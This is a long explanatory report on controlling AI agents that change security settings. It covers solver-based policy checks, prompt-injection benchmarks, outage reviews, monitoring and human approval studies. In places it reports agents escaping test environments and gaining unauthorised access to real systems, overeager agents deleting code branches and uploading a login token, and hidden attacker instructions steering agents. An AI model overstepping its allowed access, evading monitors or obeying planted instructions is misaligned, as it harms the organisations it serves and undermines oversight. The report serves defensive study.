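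### AWS's check for new access

AWS customers control access rights through the Identity and Access Management (IAM) service. AWS's *CheckNoNewAccess* describes a check that takes an existing policy, an updated policy and the policy type, and returns PASS or FAIL. PASS means that the update allows no new access, while FAIL means only that it "might allow new access".

A pass is stronger evidence than a fail because the solver sometimes can't reach an answer. AWS's *Checks for validating policies* explains that in those rare cases the check fails the policy, so that a pass gives "a high degree of assurance". This suits pre-approval well because the organisation acts automatically only on a pass, and an unnecessary fail takes up a few minutes of somebody's time.

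The solver technology is called Zelkova. Backes and colleagues show why it analyzes what a policy means instead of searching for suspicious text. In one of their examples, a policy lets anyone send messages to a queue if the message comes from a particular source. Adding the prefix "ForAllValues" to that condition makes a variant that looks at least as strict, but the condition is now also met when a request names no source, so anyone can send messages to the queue. Zelkova identified the variant as open to the world. It was also fast enough to run on every edit. In a test on one million randomly chosen questions, it answered 99% within 160 milliseconds.

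AWS's *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* describes a policy edit that fails a check. The existing policy lets users start and stop a virtual server only if its "Owner" tag matches their username. The new version allows both actions without that condition, so users could stop one another's servers. In the example, the check runs whenever a developer proposes an edit to a policy file, and any failure is posted as a comment on the proposal.

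AWS customers can compare a policy with its previous version or with a reference policy, which sets the most access allowed. For policies that describe what an account may do, AWS recommends a reference policy that allows everything and then denies whatever the check should catch. This is convenient for developers, whose work varies, but anything the writer forgot to deny will pass. For an agent with one narrow job, it seems safer to list the access it may grant and let everything else fail, even if a person then has to review more harmless edits.

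### The same formula applied to an agent's own permissions

Progent uses this approach to control what an agent may do during a task. A model writes a policy for the task, listing which tools the agent may use and with what inputs, and proposes updates as the agent learns more. A solver classifies each update. If the new policy permits nothing the old one prohibited, Progent applies it automatically. Any other update needs approval, even if it also removes some permissions.

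Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks in which attackers hide instructions in emails, web pages and other material the agent reads. Only 6% of the updates added permissions. If security changes followed a similar pattern, people would need to review about one in seventeen, but firewall work may not resemble office tasks.

Attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% with it. The solver contributed little to that result, because in this test the system approved every expansion automatically. A policy written at the start of each task and never updated alone cut the rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. Shi and colleagues warn that people who wrongly approve an expansion can still undo the protection.

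### ActGov: rules that a model writes and a solver checks

A model can also draft the rules themselves. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, September 2026) has a model write the rules for an agent's actions and deploys them only after a solver has checked them. The rules cover actions such as sending an email or making a payment, so the results are evidence about the method but don't show how it would perform on firewalls.

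The drafting model receives descriptions of the agent's tools, records of ordinary tasks, which show where the rules are too strict, and examples of successful attacks, which show where they are too loose. A solver then looks for a case where the proposed rules would violate a fixed safety requirement, for example by letting text planted by an attacker cause data to leave the system. If it finds one, the model must revise the rules. Once the solver finds none for any requirement, administrators confirm the rules, and ActGov freezes them before the agent starts work. The search resembles the one for new access, but it checks the rules against fixed requirements instead of the old policy.

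In the main experiments, GPT-5.5 drafted the rules over ten rounds, and people reviewed them. The table shows the results on AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks often require agents to follow legitimate third-party instructions while ignoring malicious ones.

| Model running the agent | Tasks completed without a defence | Tasks completed with ActGov | Successful attacks without a defence | Successful attacks with ActGov |
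|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-flash | 66.7% | 66.7% | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 65.0% | 61.7% | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 76.7% | 60.0% | 8.6% | 0.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 46.7% | 43.3% | 11.1% | 0.7% |

The test set had 280 attacks, so these rates correspond to one or two successful attacks per model. On AgentDojo, no attack succeeded against any of the four models, but the drop in completed tasks was larger for most of them. Qwen, for example, went from completing 85.7% of tasks to 71.4%.

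The rules were much less useful when Zhang and colleagues removed the human review, cut the process to five rounds and used less training material. Attacks still succeeded at most 0.7% of the time, but agents completed 53.3% of ordinary tasks under the best automatically written rules and only about 30% under rules written by two other models. The solver can reject rules that break a safety requirement, but it doesn't check whether the rules allow agents to complete ordinary tasks.

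Rules also transferred badly to new work. With rules developed on AgentDojo, the DeepSeek agent completed 10% of the ordinary AgentDyn tasks. The rules blocked nearly everything, so no attacks succeeded either. Blocking too much is better than letting attacks through, but an organisation has to redo its limits when it gives an agent a different job.

The proof also relies on categories such as "this address came from the user" and "this address came from untrusted text", and a language model assigns some of them while the agent is working. If the model labels an attacker's address as the user's, the rules can permit the action even though the solver's proof is correct. A policy check for security controls should therefore take as many facts as possible directly from the configuration. Zhang and colleagues also didn't test ActGov without the solver, so their results don't show how much the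 solver contributed compared with the rules and the reviewers.

ActGov's instructions for each round include a limit on the size of changes, called a "change budget", which caps how many rules the model may add or modify. Because the cap is part of the prompt, it works only if the model complies. A policy check could enforce the cap by counting the changes and rejecting any proposal that exceeds it.

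### Tightening changes that lock people out

A policy that denies everything to everyone adds no access, so it satisfies the formula. An agent responding to an attack could lock out every administrator, including the ones who would have to reverse the change.

The remedy is to check for lost access as well. People list the requests that must always succeed, such as an emergency administrator account changing the sign-in policy. Call that set Required. A change passes only if

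Required − Allow(new) = ∅

and it also stays under the ceiling. Backes and colleagues describe both kinds of bound, and Amazon uses them together in its own organisation. Barnett, D’Antoni and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine*, report that an internal tool examines proposed changes to organisation-wide access limits before anyone applies them. It checks that the change doesn't permit anything forbidden and doesn't take away permissions that applications need.

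An agent can also use such a list to correct its mistakes. *CloudFix* (2025) starts with a faulty AWS policy and a set of requests that the policy must allow or deny. A language model repairs the policy, and a solver verifies the result.

Somebody still has to write the list, and will probably omit rare cases, such as an accountant who signs in once a quarter. The list also has to reflect real conditions. A policy might allow administrators to sign in with a code from a phone, which satisfies a requirement that "administrators can sign in", but if none of them has registered a phone, they are all locked out. The formula therefore reduces the need for report-only mode and staged rollout but does not replace them.

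### Edits that are harmless only on their own

If each edit to a policy must permit no more than the previous version did, a long series of small edits can't gradually add access. With a ceiling, the agent can add access step by step, but the total never exceeds the ceiling because the check examines the whole resulting policy each time. The total can still reach the ceiling, so the limits also cap the number of rules.

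The formula is weaker when several policies decide the same request. In AWS, a file store can have one policy and the account that uses it can have another. Suppose the store's policy allows a reporting account in the same company account to read its files, but the reporting account's own policy contains only a statement denying this. The deny overrides the permission. If an agent deletes the deny statement, the reporting account can read the files. But a comparison of the old and new versions of its policy finds no new access, because neither version permits anything on its own.

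Two edits can also combine to grant access that neither grants alone. Barnett and colleagues give the example of a role called Ace in one company's AWS account and a store called Photo in another's. Ace can read the photos if Photo's policy grants access to Ace's company and Ace's own policy also grants access. AWS refuses the request if only one of the policies does. Two agents could each propose one of these edits at the same time, and checking each edit separately against the live system would show that Ace still had no access.

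A system can address this by checking all the relevant policies together and applying edits one at a time, with a new check just before each. The second agent's edit would then fail the check. Barnett and colleagues built a tool that models how AWS combines its policies. It matched the real system in all of roughly 1,500 test cases and answered 99% of a million requests within 349 milliseconds, so the larger check isn't too slow. But when they published, the tool was an internal service. The check that AWS documents for customers covers only the policies they submit, so a customer with several interacting policies needs additional analysis or a person to review edits to them.

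### A wrong reference policy

Passing the check shows only that a change stays within the reference policy. If the old policy already let every supplier read every price, an edit that leaves that access in place adds no new access and passes.

References written for the purpose can also be wrong. In AWS, a permission called PassRole lets its holder give a role and its rights to a service such as a virtual server. Someone with few rights could give a powerful role to a server and then act through it. A reference that allows PassRole for every role would let an agent gain privileges this way without failing the check. AWS's example therefore denies PassRole for a group of sensitive roles. AWS also warns that its checks can't determine whether an outside account belongs to the customer's organisation, so a reference that relies on that distinction won't work as its writer expects.

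Having a language model write the ceiling is risky. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) uses the example of a request to give developers read access to project files. A model might cover everything whose name starts with "project-" when the files are all under "project-data/". A good ceiling would expose this mistake in an ordinary edit, but if the mistake were in the ceiling itself, every later check would be too lenient.

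*Reparo* (2026) deals with applications that have no reliable reference. One model writes the policy from evidence in the application's code repository, and a different model uses the same evidence to write tests of how the policy should behave. After repair, 99% to 100% of the policies passed the policy language's official validation tools, but a policy that passes can still give access to the wrong people. Using a second model helps if the first misreads the evidence, but both may go wrong if the evidence is misleading.

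The best protection is to treat the reference as a security control. Any edit to it should be a normal change, approved by someone who doesn't run the agent. Before using it, the team should test it with policies that should fail, such as one that opens the payroll server, and with some that should pass. The agent must not be able to edit it. In AWS's walkthrough, the reference is a file in a storage bucket, so anyone who could overwrite that file could loosen the limits without changing the check itself.

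### Changes to logs

Allow(P) describes what people and programs may do, but not whether the system records those actions. If an agent switches off the audit log, everyone's access stays the same, so the formula shows no difference.

AWS partly addresses this with a separate check for whether a policy gives anyone permission to take particular actions. In AWS's example, the check looks for permission to stop or delete the logs of CloudTrail, its service for recording account activity. This can keep an agent from gaining the power to switch off logging, but it doesn't examine the edits made by an agent whose job includes managing log settings.

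For those edits, the organisation can write a similar formula in the opposite direction. Let Record(L) be the set of events that log settings L record. A change loses no records if

Record(old) − Record(new) = ∅

This would catch a filter that drops failed sign-ins, including one that an agent added to reduce noise. The settings also need separate limits on other features, such as how long the system keeps records and who can delete them. For example, a log that captures every event but erases it after an hour would still satisfy the formula.

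Neither formula can detect a log that stops working while its settings stay the same, such as when a database upgrade interrupts auditing. A program outside the agent's control can catch this by triggering a harmless test event after each change and confirming that the event appears in the log.

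## The case for acting first and reviewing afterwards

Some defensive changes lose most of their value if they wait for a person to approve them. If intruders are moving from the supplier's network into the manufacturer's, closing the port immediately may stop them. After half an hour they may already be inside, and closing it may only cut off the supplier. Supporters of acting first would let software make such a change immediately, notify the people responsible and keep the change easy to reverse.

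The software can work within limits that people approved in advance, but it may still be wrong about whether an attack is happening. A solver can prove that closing a port grants no new access, but not that anyone is attacking through that port. Acting first therefore makes sense only if waiting would do more harm than the occasional false alarm, and if people can reverse the changes that false alarms trigger.

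### The speed of intruders

Security companies measure breakout time, which is how long an intruder takes to move from the first machine they access to another. CrowdStrike's 2026 Global Threat Report put the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes, down from 48 minutes the year before, and the fastest at 27 seconds. CrowdStrike sells products that respond to attacks automatically, and its figures cover only the intrusions it observed, which aren't a random sample.

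Even if the figures are right, the average doesn't rule out human approval. An on-call analyst who needs fifteen minutes to respond would still beat the average intruder if the alert came immediately, but not if it came twenty minutes late. No approval process could keep up with the 27-second case, though stopping an intruder after a few machines is still much better than stopping them after hundreds.

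Whether to wait also depends on what a false alarm costs. Acting first is worthwhile if

p × H > (1 − p) × C

where p is the probability that the attack is real, H is the extra harm the intruders would do while the system waited for a person, and C is the cost of acting on a false alarm. Suppose the system is 90% sure. If wrongly closing the supplier's port costs $2,000 in delayed orders, acting first pays off when waiting would allow more than about $220 of harm. If the system would instead shut down the whole ordering server, at a cost of $200,000, the threshold rises to about $22,000. A company with analysts on duty all night has a smaller H than one whose only analyst is asleep, so it has less reason to let software act alone.

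### Emergency changes without a person

Change management already lets people act first in an emergency. An analyst who closes a port at three in the morning decides that there is an emergency, and colleagues can ask about that decision the next day. If software closes the port instead, the organisation has to make most of that decision beforehand by defining what evidence counts as an emergency, which actions the software may take, how long they last, who hears about them and how soon a person must review them. This combines the advance approval of a standard change with the later review of an emergency change.

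An AI agent shouldn't be able to declare the emergency itself, because it could then skip approval by calling any change urgent. People use the label loosely. On 3 December 2025 Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for websites, issued a firewall release marked "Emergency" for a rule against attacks on a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular framework for building websites. But according to Cloudflare's *WAF Release* (2025), the company had deployed the rule the day before, and this release changed only the rule's description. That was harmless, but an agent that could use the label so freely would rarely need approval.

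Letting the agent act before review is safer if the trigger comes from a detection system it can't alter and its emergency powers are limited to changes that tighten controls. Opening a port can also be urgent, for example when a mistaken block has stopped deliveries, but a person should still decide whether to do it, because opening a port wrongly can expose data that nobody can get back.

The later review should establish whether the attack was real, whether the action suited it, and whether the change should stay. It also needs a deadline and somebody with the authority to reverse the change. The six cyber agencies' guidance is hard to reconcile with acting first, because it calls for human approval before any high-impact action. An organisation that follows it might let an agent block one outside address, but would probably need a person to approve taking the ordering server offline.

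### Microsoft Defender's automatic attack disruption

Microsoft's threat-detection product, Defender, has a feature called automatic attack disruption that can cut off a device or an account without anyone's approval. Microsoft's agent for sign-in policies, by contrast, needs an administrator's approval before a policy takes effect.

D365 Hub's *Automatic disruption of Ransomware and BEC attacks with Microsoft 365 Defender* describes three stages. Defender first detects malicious activity and establishes high confidence that it is an attack. It then classifies the attack and identifies which devices and accounts the attacker controls. Finally, it triggers the response.

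The confidence to act before a review comes largely from combining evidence. A strange email, an unusual sign-in and a burst of file encryption on one laptop might each have an innocent explanation, but together they suggest ransomware, which encrypts files so that the attacker can demand payment. Microsoft says that Defender correlates signals from email, accounts, applications, documents, devices and networks, and that its researchers' investigations help keep false alarms down.

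Microsoft requires a high-confidence verdict, "a threshold maintained at 99% precision", to isolate a device. Precision is the share of positive verdicts that are correct, so about one in a hundred isolated devices would not have been compromised. With p at 0.99 in the formula above, acting first would be better unless a false alarm did at least 99 times as much harm as waiting. The figure is Microsoft's own, and it doesn't measure how many attacks Defender misses. It is also an average, so it doesn't rule out hundreds of wrong isolations in the same hour if a new detection rule wrongly flagged a program that every employee uses.

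An isolated device loses its external network connections but can still reach the security services it needs, including Defender. Customers can also choose other services to keep running. Microsoft supports automatic isolation on workstations, so a mistake would cut off an employee's computer rather than the ordering server.

Defender can also contain a device or a user account, or disable the account. Microsoft lists support for actions in Entra ID and in Active Directory, its older system for managing accounts, with preview support for Okta and AWS. The security team still has to investigate the attack and bring devices back online. Although Defender uses AI to detect attacks, it chooses its response from a set of known actions. An organisation could restrict an AI agent to a similar set, such as isolating a laptop or disabling an account, so that the agent couldn't invent other responses.

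Customers can exclude particular assets from automatic actions. Microsoft advises against this because it weakens protection, and allows only a Security Administrator or someone with a higher role to do it. Each new exclusion should raise an alert, because it loosens a control and an intruder who obtained such a role could exclude a machine before attacking it. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Defender 365* reports that Microsoft nevertheless exempted key systems itself because, as a Microsoft employee explains in the article, isolating machines over a false ransomware alarm would significantly disrupt operations.

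When Defender acts, the incident page marks the contained devices and accounts. One history lists every automatic and manual action, and Microsoft says staff can select an action there and choose "Undo". In *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action*, Microsoft tells them to release devices and accounts after they have dealt with the risk and finished investigating. That order matters because releasing a device or account loosens a security control, and someone hurrying to get a colleague back to work could reconnect an infected laptop.

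### Safeguards on automatic changes

Automatic expiry limits how long a mistake can last. If the manufacturer's system closes the supplier's port for four hours, a false alarm interrupts orders for at most four hours, even if nobody reads the notification. But the port would also reopen during a real attack, so the system should extend the block while the signs of attack continue, and call a second person if the first hasn't answered.

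A rate limit keeps one error from affecting everything. The manufacturer might let its system isolate ten laptops an hour. A real attack could hit 200 laptops at once, so reaching the limit should also alert someone who can raise it.

Staged rollout applies a change to a small group first and widens it only if measurements stay acceptable. A new detection rule for 3,000 laptops, for example, could start with 30, though staging isn't useful for blocking a single address. After each stage, health checks compare crashes, failed sign-ins and incoming orders with their usual levels. Four stages of five minutes would take twenty minutes, which is most of the average breakout time. The manufacturer could avoid some of that delay by applying the rule immediately to the machines under attack and in stages to the rest.

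Rollback has to work when the main system is down. If staff manage a firewall over the network it protects, a wrong rule can lock out the person who would remove it. Some network equipment therefore restores the old configuration unless somebody confirms the new one within a few minutes.

Staff also need a switch that stops the agent from making more changes. The agent's account must have no control over the switch, and staff must be able to reach it without a sign-in service that the agent might have locked. They should test it regularly, since using it also changes a live system.

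### Four outages at three companies

Reports from three companies show how well they could undo changes that went wrong. None of the changes came from an AI agent. People started some, and fixed automation made or spread the others. The cases are therefore evidence about how fast errors spread and how long recovery takes, but not about how often agents make errors.

| Outage | What changed | How fast it spread | When the operator stopped the fault | When service recovered |
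|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024 | Detection content | To machines online during a 78-minute window | After 78 minutes | About 99% of machines were back after ten days |
| Google Cloud, 12 June 2025 | Policy data | Worldwide within seconds | After 40 minutes | After up to 2 hours 40 minutes in one large region |
| Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | Database permissions, which altered a bot-detection file | Rapidly across the network, with a new file every five minutes | After about 3 hours | After about 5 hours 40 minutes |
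| Cloudflare, 5 December 2025 | A switch that turned off a firewall test tool | Across the network in about a minute | After 24 minutes | After 25 minutes |

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a program that watches for attacks on customers' computers. *Technical Details on Today's Outage* (CrowdStrike, 2024) explains that the company updates the sensor's detection content several times a day. The 19 July update targeted malicious use of named pipes, which are channels that programs use to exchange data.

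According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the definition for this type of content listed 21 inputs, but the sensor supplied only 20. The program that validated new content was also written for 21, so it accepted the update. Tests and several earlier releases had worked because they accepted any value for the 21st input. Their success was therefore poor evidence that the July update, the first to require a particular value, was safe. When the sensor tried to read the missing input, Windows crashed.

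CrowdStrike corrected the content after 78 minutes, but the correction didn't repair machines that had already crashed. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. GeekWire reported that the fix involved starting a machine in safe mode and deleting the file. At fifteen minutes each, 8.5 million machines would take more than two million hours of work.

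CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases, with time to measure the effects of an update before each wider group receives it. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) adds that customers can set separate schedules for test machines and critical systems, or keep a particular version of the content. The sensor can also detect repeated crashes and switch to safe mode by itself, which addresses the slowest part of the recovery, waiting for a person to reach each machine.

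Google Cloud's failure began in Service Control, which checks that requests to Google's services are authorised and within usage limits. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from Google's customer Ventrata, reprints Google's full incident report. Google had released new Service Control code region by region from 29 May, but this didn't expose a fault in the code because the faulty part ran only when it processed a certain kind of policy. On 12 June such a policy arrived with blank fields, and Service Control crashed around the world.

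Engineers found the cause within ten minutes. The new code had an off switch, which they had ready after about 25 minutes and had applied everywhere after 40. Most regions then recovered, but in some of the largest, the restarting servers all queried the same database and overloaded it, so engineers had to slow the restarts. Google took about an hour to post its first public notice because the outage had disabled its status service. Some customers' monitoring had also failed because it ran on Google Cloud.

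Google froze changes to Service Control after the recovery. It promised to spread global data gradually, to keep new features off by default, and to keep its monitoring and communications running during an outage. On 27 February 2026, another configuration change caused trouble in a safety filter that serves all Gemini models. Google Cloud (2026) reports that an automated alert came after 17 minutes and that the disruption lasted 1 hour 58 minutes. Google again promised stricter validation during rollouts. The incident suggests that a company has to add these safeguards to one system after another. It doesn't show that Google broke its earlier promises, because the filter is a different service from Service Control.

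In November 2025, Cloudflare caused the first of its two outages while making its database permissions more precise. According to *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025), the change made a query return duplicate rows. The query produced a file for Cloudflare's bot-detection system, and the duplicates pushed the file past the 200 entries the software could handle. Websites on the newer version of Cloudflare's traffic-handling software returned errors. The older version gave all traffic a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked likely bots also blocked real visitors.

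Engineers took a long time to work out what to roll back. Only part of the database had received the change, so good and bad files alternated and the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's status page also went down by coincidence, and staff suspected an attack. They were not confident about the cause until two hours after the first errors. They then stopped the automatic file updates and inserted an old file by hand.

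The second outage happened in December, during Cloudflare's response to the React flaw. Engineers were gradually increasing how much of each web request the firewall could inspect (Cloudflare, 2025). An internal test tool didn't support the larger size, so they turned it off with a switch designed to disable faulty rules quickly. They followed the standard procedure, but nobody had ever used the switch on that type of rule. Using it this way triggered an old programming error, and websites that accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's traffic began returning errors.

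The change reached the whole network in one minute, and the first automated alert came two minutes later. If the switch had acted on only 1% of servers for the first five minutes, the same alert might have come while the other 99% still worked. Cloudflare already released software this way, but not configuration changes.

Cloudflare's own security controls also slowed both recoveries. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) acknowledges that these controls kept staff from tools they needed for repairs. In November, many customers couldn't sign in to change their settings either, because the sign-in page relied on a Cloudflare service that was down.

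Cloudflare finished a programme of work in spring 2026, and most of its internal configuration changes now go out gradually, with health monitoring and automatic rollback. If a system can't read a new configuration, it keeps using the old one where possible. The company built backup access for 18 important services, and more than 200 staff practised emergency procedures in April 2026.

### Why restoring service can take longer than stopping the fault

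An automated clean-up task caused another Cloudflare outage, on 20 February 2026. In *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, Tuber and Trumic (2026) explain that the task should have removed only the customer address ranges marked for deletion. It sent a request with an empty value, which the receiving system treated as a request for every range. The task then started deleting them. Customers' services became unreachable as their addresses disappeared from the internet's routing system.

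An engineer stopped the task after 50 minutes, when it had switched off about 1,100 ranges, a quarter of those customers had brought to Cloudflare. The rest stayed on because the task worked through the list gradually. Restoring everything took more than four hours longer. Some customers could switch their ranges back on themselves, but the task had also removed the settings that connected about 300 ranges to Cloudflare's services, and engineers had to restore those settings separately.

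Cloudflare had written the task to replace risky manual work, as part of its programme to make changes safer. The company has since planned to save snapshots of its configuration so that it can restore them quickly, and to add a circuit breaker that would stop changes that happen too fast or affect too much.

An organisation can avoid some of this work by limiting an agent to actions that are simple to reverse. Disabling an account is easy to undo, but deleting it may also remove group memberships and stored files. Before each action, the system should save the current state outside the agent's control. It should also check for later edits before restoring that state, or the rollback may erase someone else's work.

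An organisation also has to decide what happens when a control breaks. A control that fails open lets requests through, and one that fails closed refuses them. After their outages, Google and Cloudflare moved towards failing open in some places to keep services running. Failing open is sensible for a bot score on a public website, but on the payroll server, an intruder who could crash the check could get past it. An organisation that lets agents change its controls should decide case by case, as Cloudflare does.

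The outages are also weak evidence about loosening changes. Each produced crashes, error pages or failed connections, so monitoring systems or users detected it within minutes. A mistaken loosening change produces no such errors, so health checks that count failures would not stop its rollout.

### After-the-fact review at AI companies

AI companies use agents heavily in their own work and have begun to review some of that work afterwards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists two relevant safeguards. In offline monitoring, automated systems check records of what employees' Claude Code agents did for signs of misbehaviour. In pull-request monitoring, they examine pull requests, which are proposed edits to a shared body of code.

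Offline monitoring can find that an agent opened a port yesterday, but the port has been open since then. A check on a pull request can stop that kind of change before it reaches the live system, provided the check finishes before anyone merges it.

In August 2026, Anthropic extended its offline monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes this as one of several changes after three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. A misconfigured test environment, run by another organisation, had given the models internet access. Anthropic investigated after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment.

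Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but for most it ran automated reviews on only a sample of the records afterwards. Sampling is better at finding repeated behavior than single events. If a company reviews a random 5% of an agent's actions, it has a 95% chance of missing any particular bad one. Even if the agent makes 20 bad changes, the company has about a 36% chance of missing them all (0.95 to the power of 20).

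People can also dismiss a correct warning. During a separate review of the tasks it uses to train its models, Anthropic found that staff had wrongly marked some automated warnings as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in use for longer. The company is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

After the incidents, Anthropic stopped relying on later review for the most dangerous actions in its internal cybersecurity evaluations. A classifier, a program that sorts actions into permitted and suspicious ones, now checks for attempts to escape a test environment. When it flags one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also uses automated review to check changes to the code that defines its infrastructure before they are merged.

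## How well people and AI agents judge security changes

Supporters of a ban believe that agents get security changes wrong too often. Supporters of human approval believe that an engineer will notice these errors, while people who prefer a policy check or a later review doubt that the engineer will notice many of them. Researchers can test these beliefs by measuring how often people and agents make errors in security changes and how often reviewers detect them. Companies more often publish the share of requests that people approve, which doesn't measure either rate.

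### What an approval rate can show

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked users for permission before writing a file, running a command or using the network. Users approved roughly 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering article from May 2026. The company concluded that people pay less attention to each request as the number of requests grows.

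The 93% approval rate doesn't prove this by itself. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 70 are mistakes. A reviewer who refuses exactly those 70 approves 93% of the requests, and so does one who refuses 70 at random and catches about five of the mistakes. If only one request in 1,000 were a mistake, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. Judging the quality of the review requires knowing which requests were mistakes and how many of them the reviewer refused.

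People also supervise differently as they gain experience. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports figures from a February 2026 Anthropic study. New users let Claude Code act without asking permission about 20% of the time, while users with 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this to mean that experienced users step in when the agent goes off track instead of checking each step, and acknowledges that they need enough skill and attention to notice when it does.

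Interrupting an agent works reasonably well when it spends half an hour writing unreleased code, but badly when it changes a firewall rule, because the change takes effect at once. If an engineer stops the agent a minute after it opens a port, the port stays open until someone closes it.

Change boards approve changes at rates similar to those of Claude Code's users. The Financial Conduct Authority, a British regulator, found that boards at the firms it reviewed approved over 90% of major changes, and that some boards rejected nothing in 2019. High Scalability's *The Swedbank Outage shows that Change Controls don't work* (2023) argues that a board with a 100% approval rate is not a control. That slightly overstates the case, because engineers may drop or repair a weak proposal when they know a board will read it. Still, if a board has refused nothing all year, its decisions don't show that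 it would refuse a bad change.

### Research on change boards

The best-known research on change approval comes from DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), which surveys organisations about how they build and run software. It measured the change fail rate, the share of changes that disrupt a service and need a repair. In the 2018 book *Accelerate*, Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim reported that organisations requiring approval from outside the team delivered changes more slowly, took longer to restore service and had no better change fail rate. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes their conclusion that such approval was worse than having no approval process.

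DORA's 2019 report reached a similar result. According to DORA's *Streamlining change approval*, the researchers found no evidence that more formal external review was associated with fewer failed changes. Their data also supported the explanation that slow approval does harm by leading teams to release work in larger batches, which have more ways to fail. DORA recommends review by a colleague on the same team, supported by automated tests and monitoring. The board would then coordinate teams and improve the process instead of inspecting individual changes.

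*The New Change Management*, a later report by the advisory firm Forrester, reports that effective change management correlated strongly with better availability. Sending every change to a board, whatever its risk, did not correlate with better availability or a lower failure rate.

These are correlations, and the cause could run the other way. DORA notes that organisations often respond to unstable systems by adding approvals, so some of the slow, failure-prone organisations may have had these problems before they set up their boards. The correlations therefore don't establish that abolishing a board makes systems more stable.

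The outcome DORA measures is also the wrong one for many security changes, because a rule that mistakenly permits too much disrupts no service and would probably count as a success. DORA's work gives good reason to doubt that a distant committee prevents outages, but it provides very little evidence about whether a knowledgeable reviewer catches a change that loosens a control too much.

### Dangerous commands in permission prompts

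Researchers can measure detection directly by planting mistakes. Anthropic published such a study in August 2026 in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Testers worked with the agent as usual. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it did no harm.

The testers refused 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. This drop is much better evidence of fatigue than the 93% approval rate, because the testers should have refused every one of these commands.

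Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, a feature in which AI classifiers allow or block the agent's actions. Auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89%, and did equally well in long and short sessions. It relies on a model's judgement, which can be wrong, so it isn't a policy check in the sense of fixed rules.

In the published counts, auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. Together they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than auto mode alone. Auto mode let 116 commands through, and testers caught about 5% of those. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have caught about 16 instead of 6. So people were more likely to miss the commands that auto mode missed, which weakens the argument that a person and a model make a strong pair because they make different mistakes.

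Anthropic sells the product and had just made auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers may also have cared less than an engineer would about a live firewall. They saw only a command in a prompt, whereas someone approving a firewall rule ought to have the ticket, the computed effects and a separate role. The study is therefore strong evidence against rapid approval during other work, but weaker evidence against careful review of a single change.

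Auto mode is less effective against "overeager" actions, which go beyond what the user intended. Anthropic reported in May that auto mode catches roughly 83% of these before the agent carries them out, so about one in six gets through. In March 2026, Anthropic gave examples from its internal log: an agent deleted remote branches of code after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to restructure a production database. An overeager agent might change a firewall to open a whole network because one supplier couldn't connect.

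Comparing approvers requires knowing how many good changes each one refuses, as well as how many dangerous ones it detects. A program that refused every command would detect every dangerous one but would be useless. In the separation-of-duties study, strict separation also blocked about one legitimate task in nine.

### Reviewers who see an agent's advice

An approver usually sees the agent's recommendation along with the change. Microsoft has run two randomised trials of how this affects people's judgement, one with good advice and one that deliberately included bad advice.

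The first trial, reported in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (Bono, Cheng and Lozano, 2025), tested the sign-in policy agent that Microsoft sells with Entra. The participants were 162 identity administrators hired through the freelance marketplace Upwork, and most reported more than three years' experience. All worked in a simulated small organisation, and a random half could see the agent's suggestions. Each task had a maximum score of 1.

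| Task | Average score without the agent | Average score with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Find two policies that should be merged | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Identify which recommended policies are missing | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| Plan a rollout in phases | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Add new users to the right policy | 0.49 | 0.76 |

Administrators with the agent had a 48% higher total score and needed 43% less time to reach the same accuracy. The missing-policy task used an F1 score, which falls when people overlook a missing policy or name one that isn't missing. Unaided administrators did very badly on this task, possibly in part because they put in little effort. They spent only about four and a half minutes on it, compared with more than sixteen on the rollout plan, and the pay rewarded speed as well as accuracy.

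These results cast doubt on the assumption that experienced people are a safe baseline. About half the unaided administrators failed to add new users to the right policy, even though the marking was lenient. An answer earned the full score of 1 if it named the right policy and at least half the right users, so an administrator could earn it while leaving almost half of the new staff without a required sign-in check.

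The trial doesn't show whether the administrators would have caught a harmful suggestion. Bono and colleagues acknowledge they did not measure over-reliance on the agent. Scores would rise whether administrators checked each good suggestion or simply copied it.

Microsoft's other trial did test bad advice, though on emails instead of security settings. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, had 167 security analysts each judge 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group saw an AI agent's verdict and explanation for each email, and a control group saw neither. For every analyst, Bono reversed the agent's verdict on one malicious email and one harmless one, and attached a plausible false explanation.

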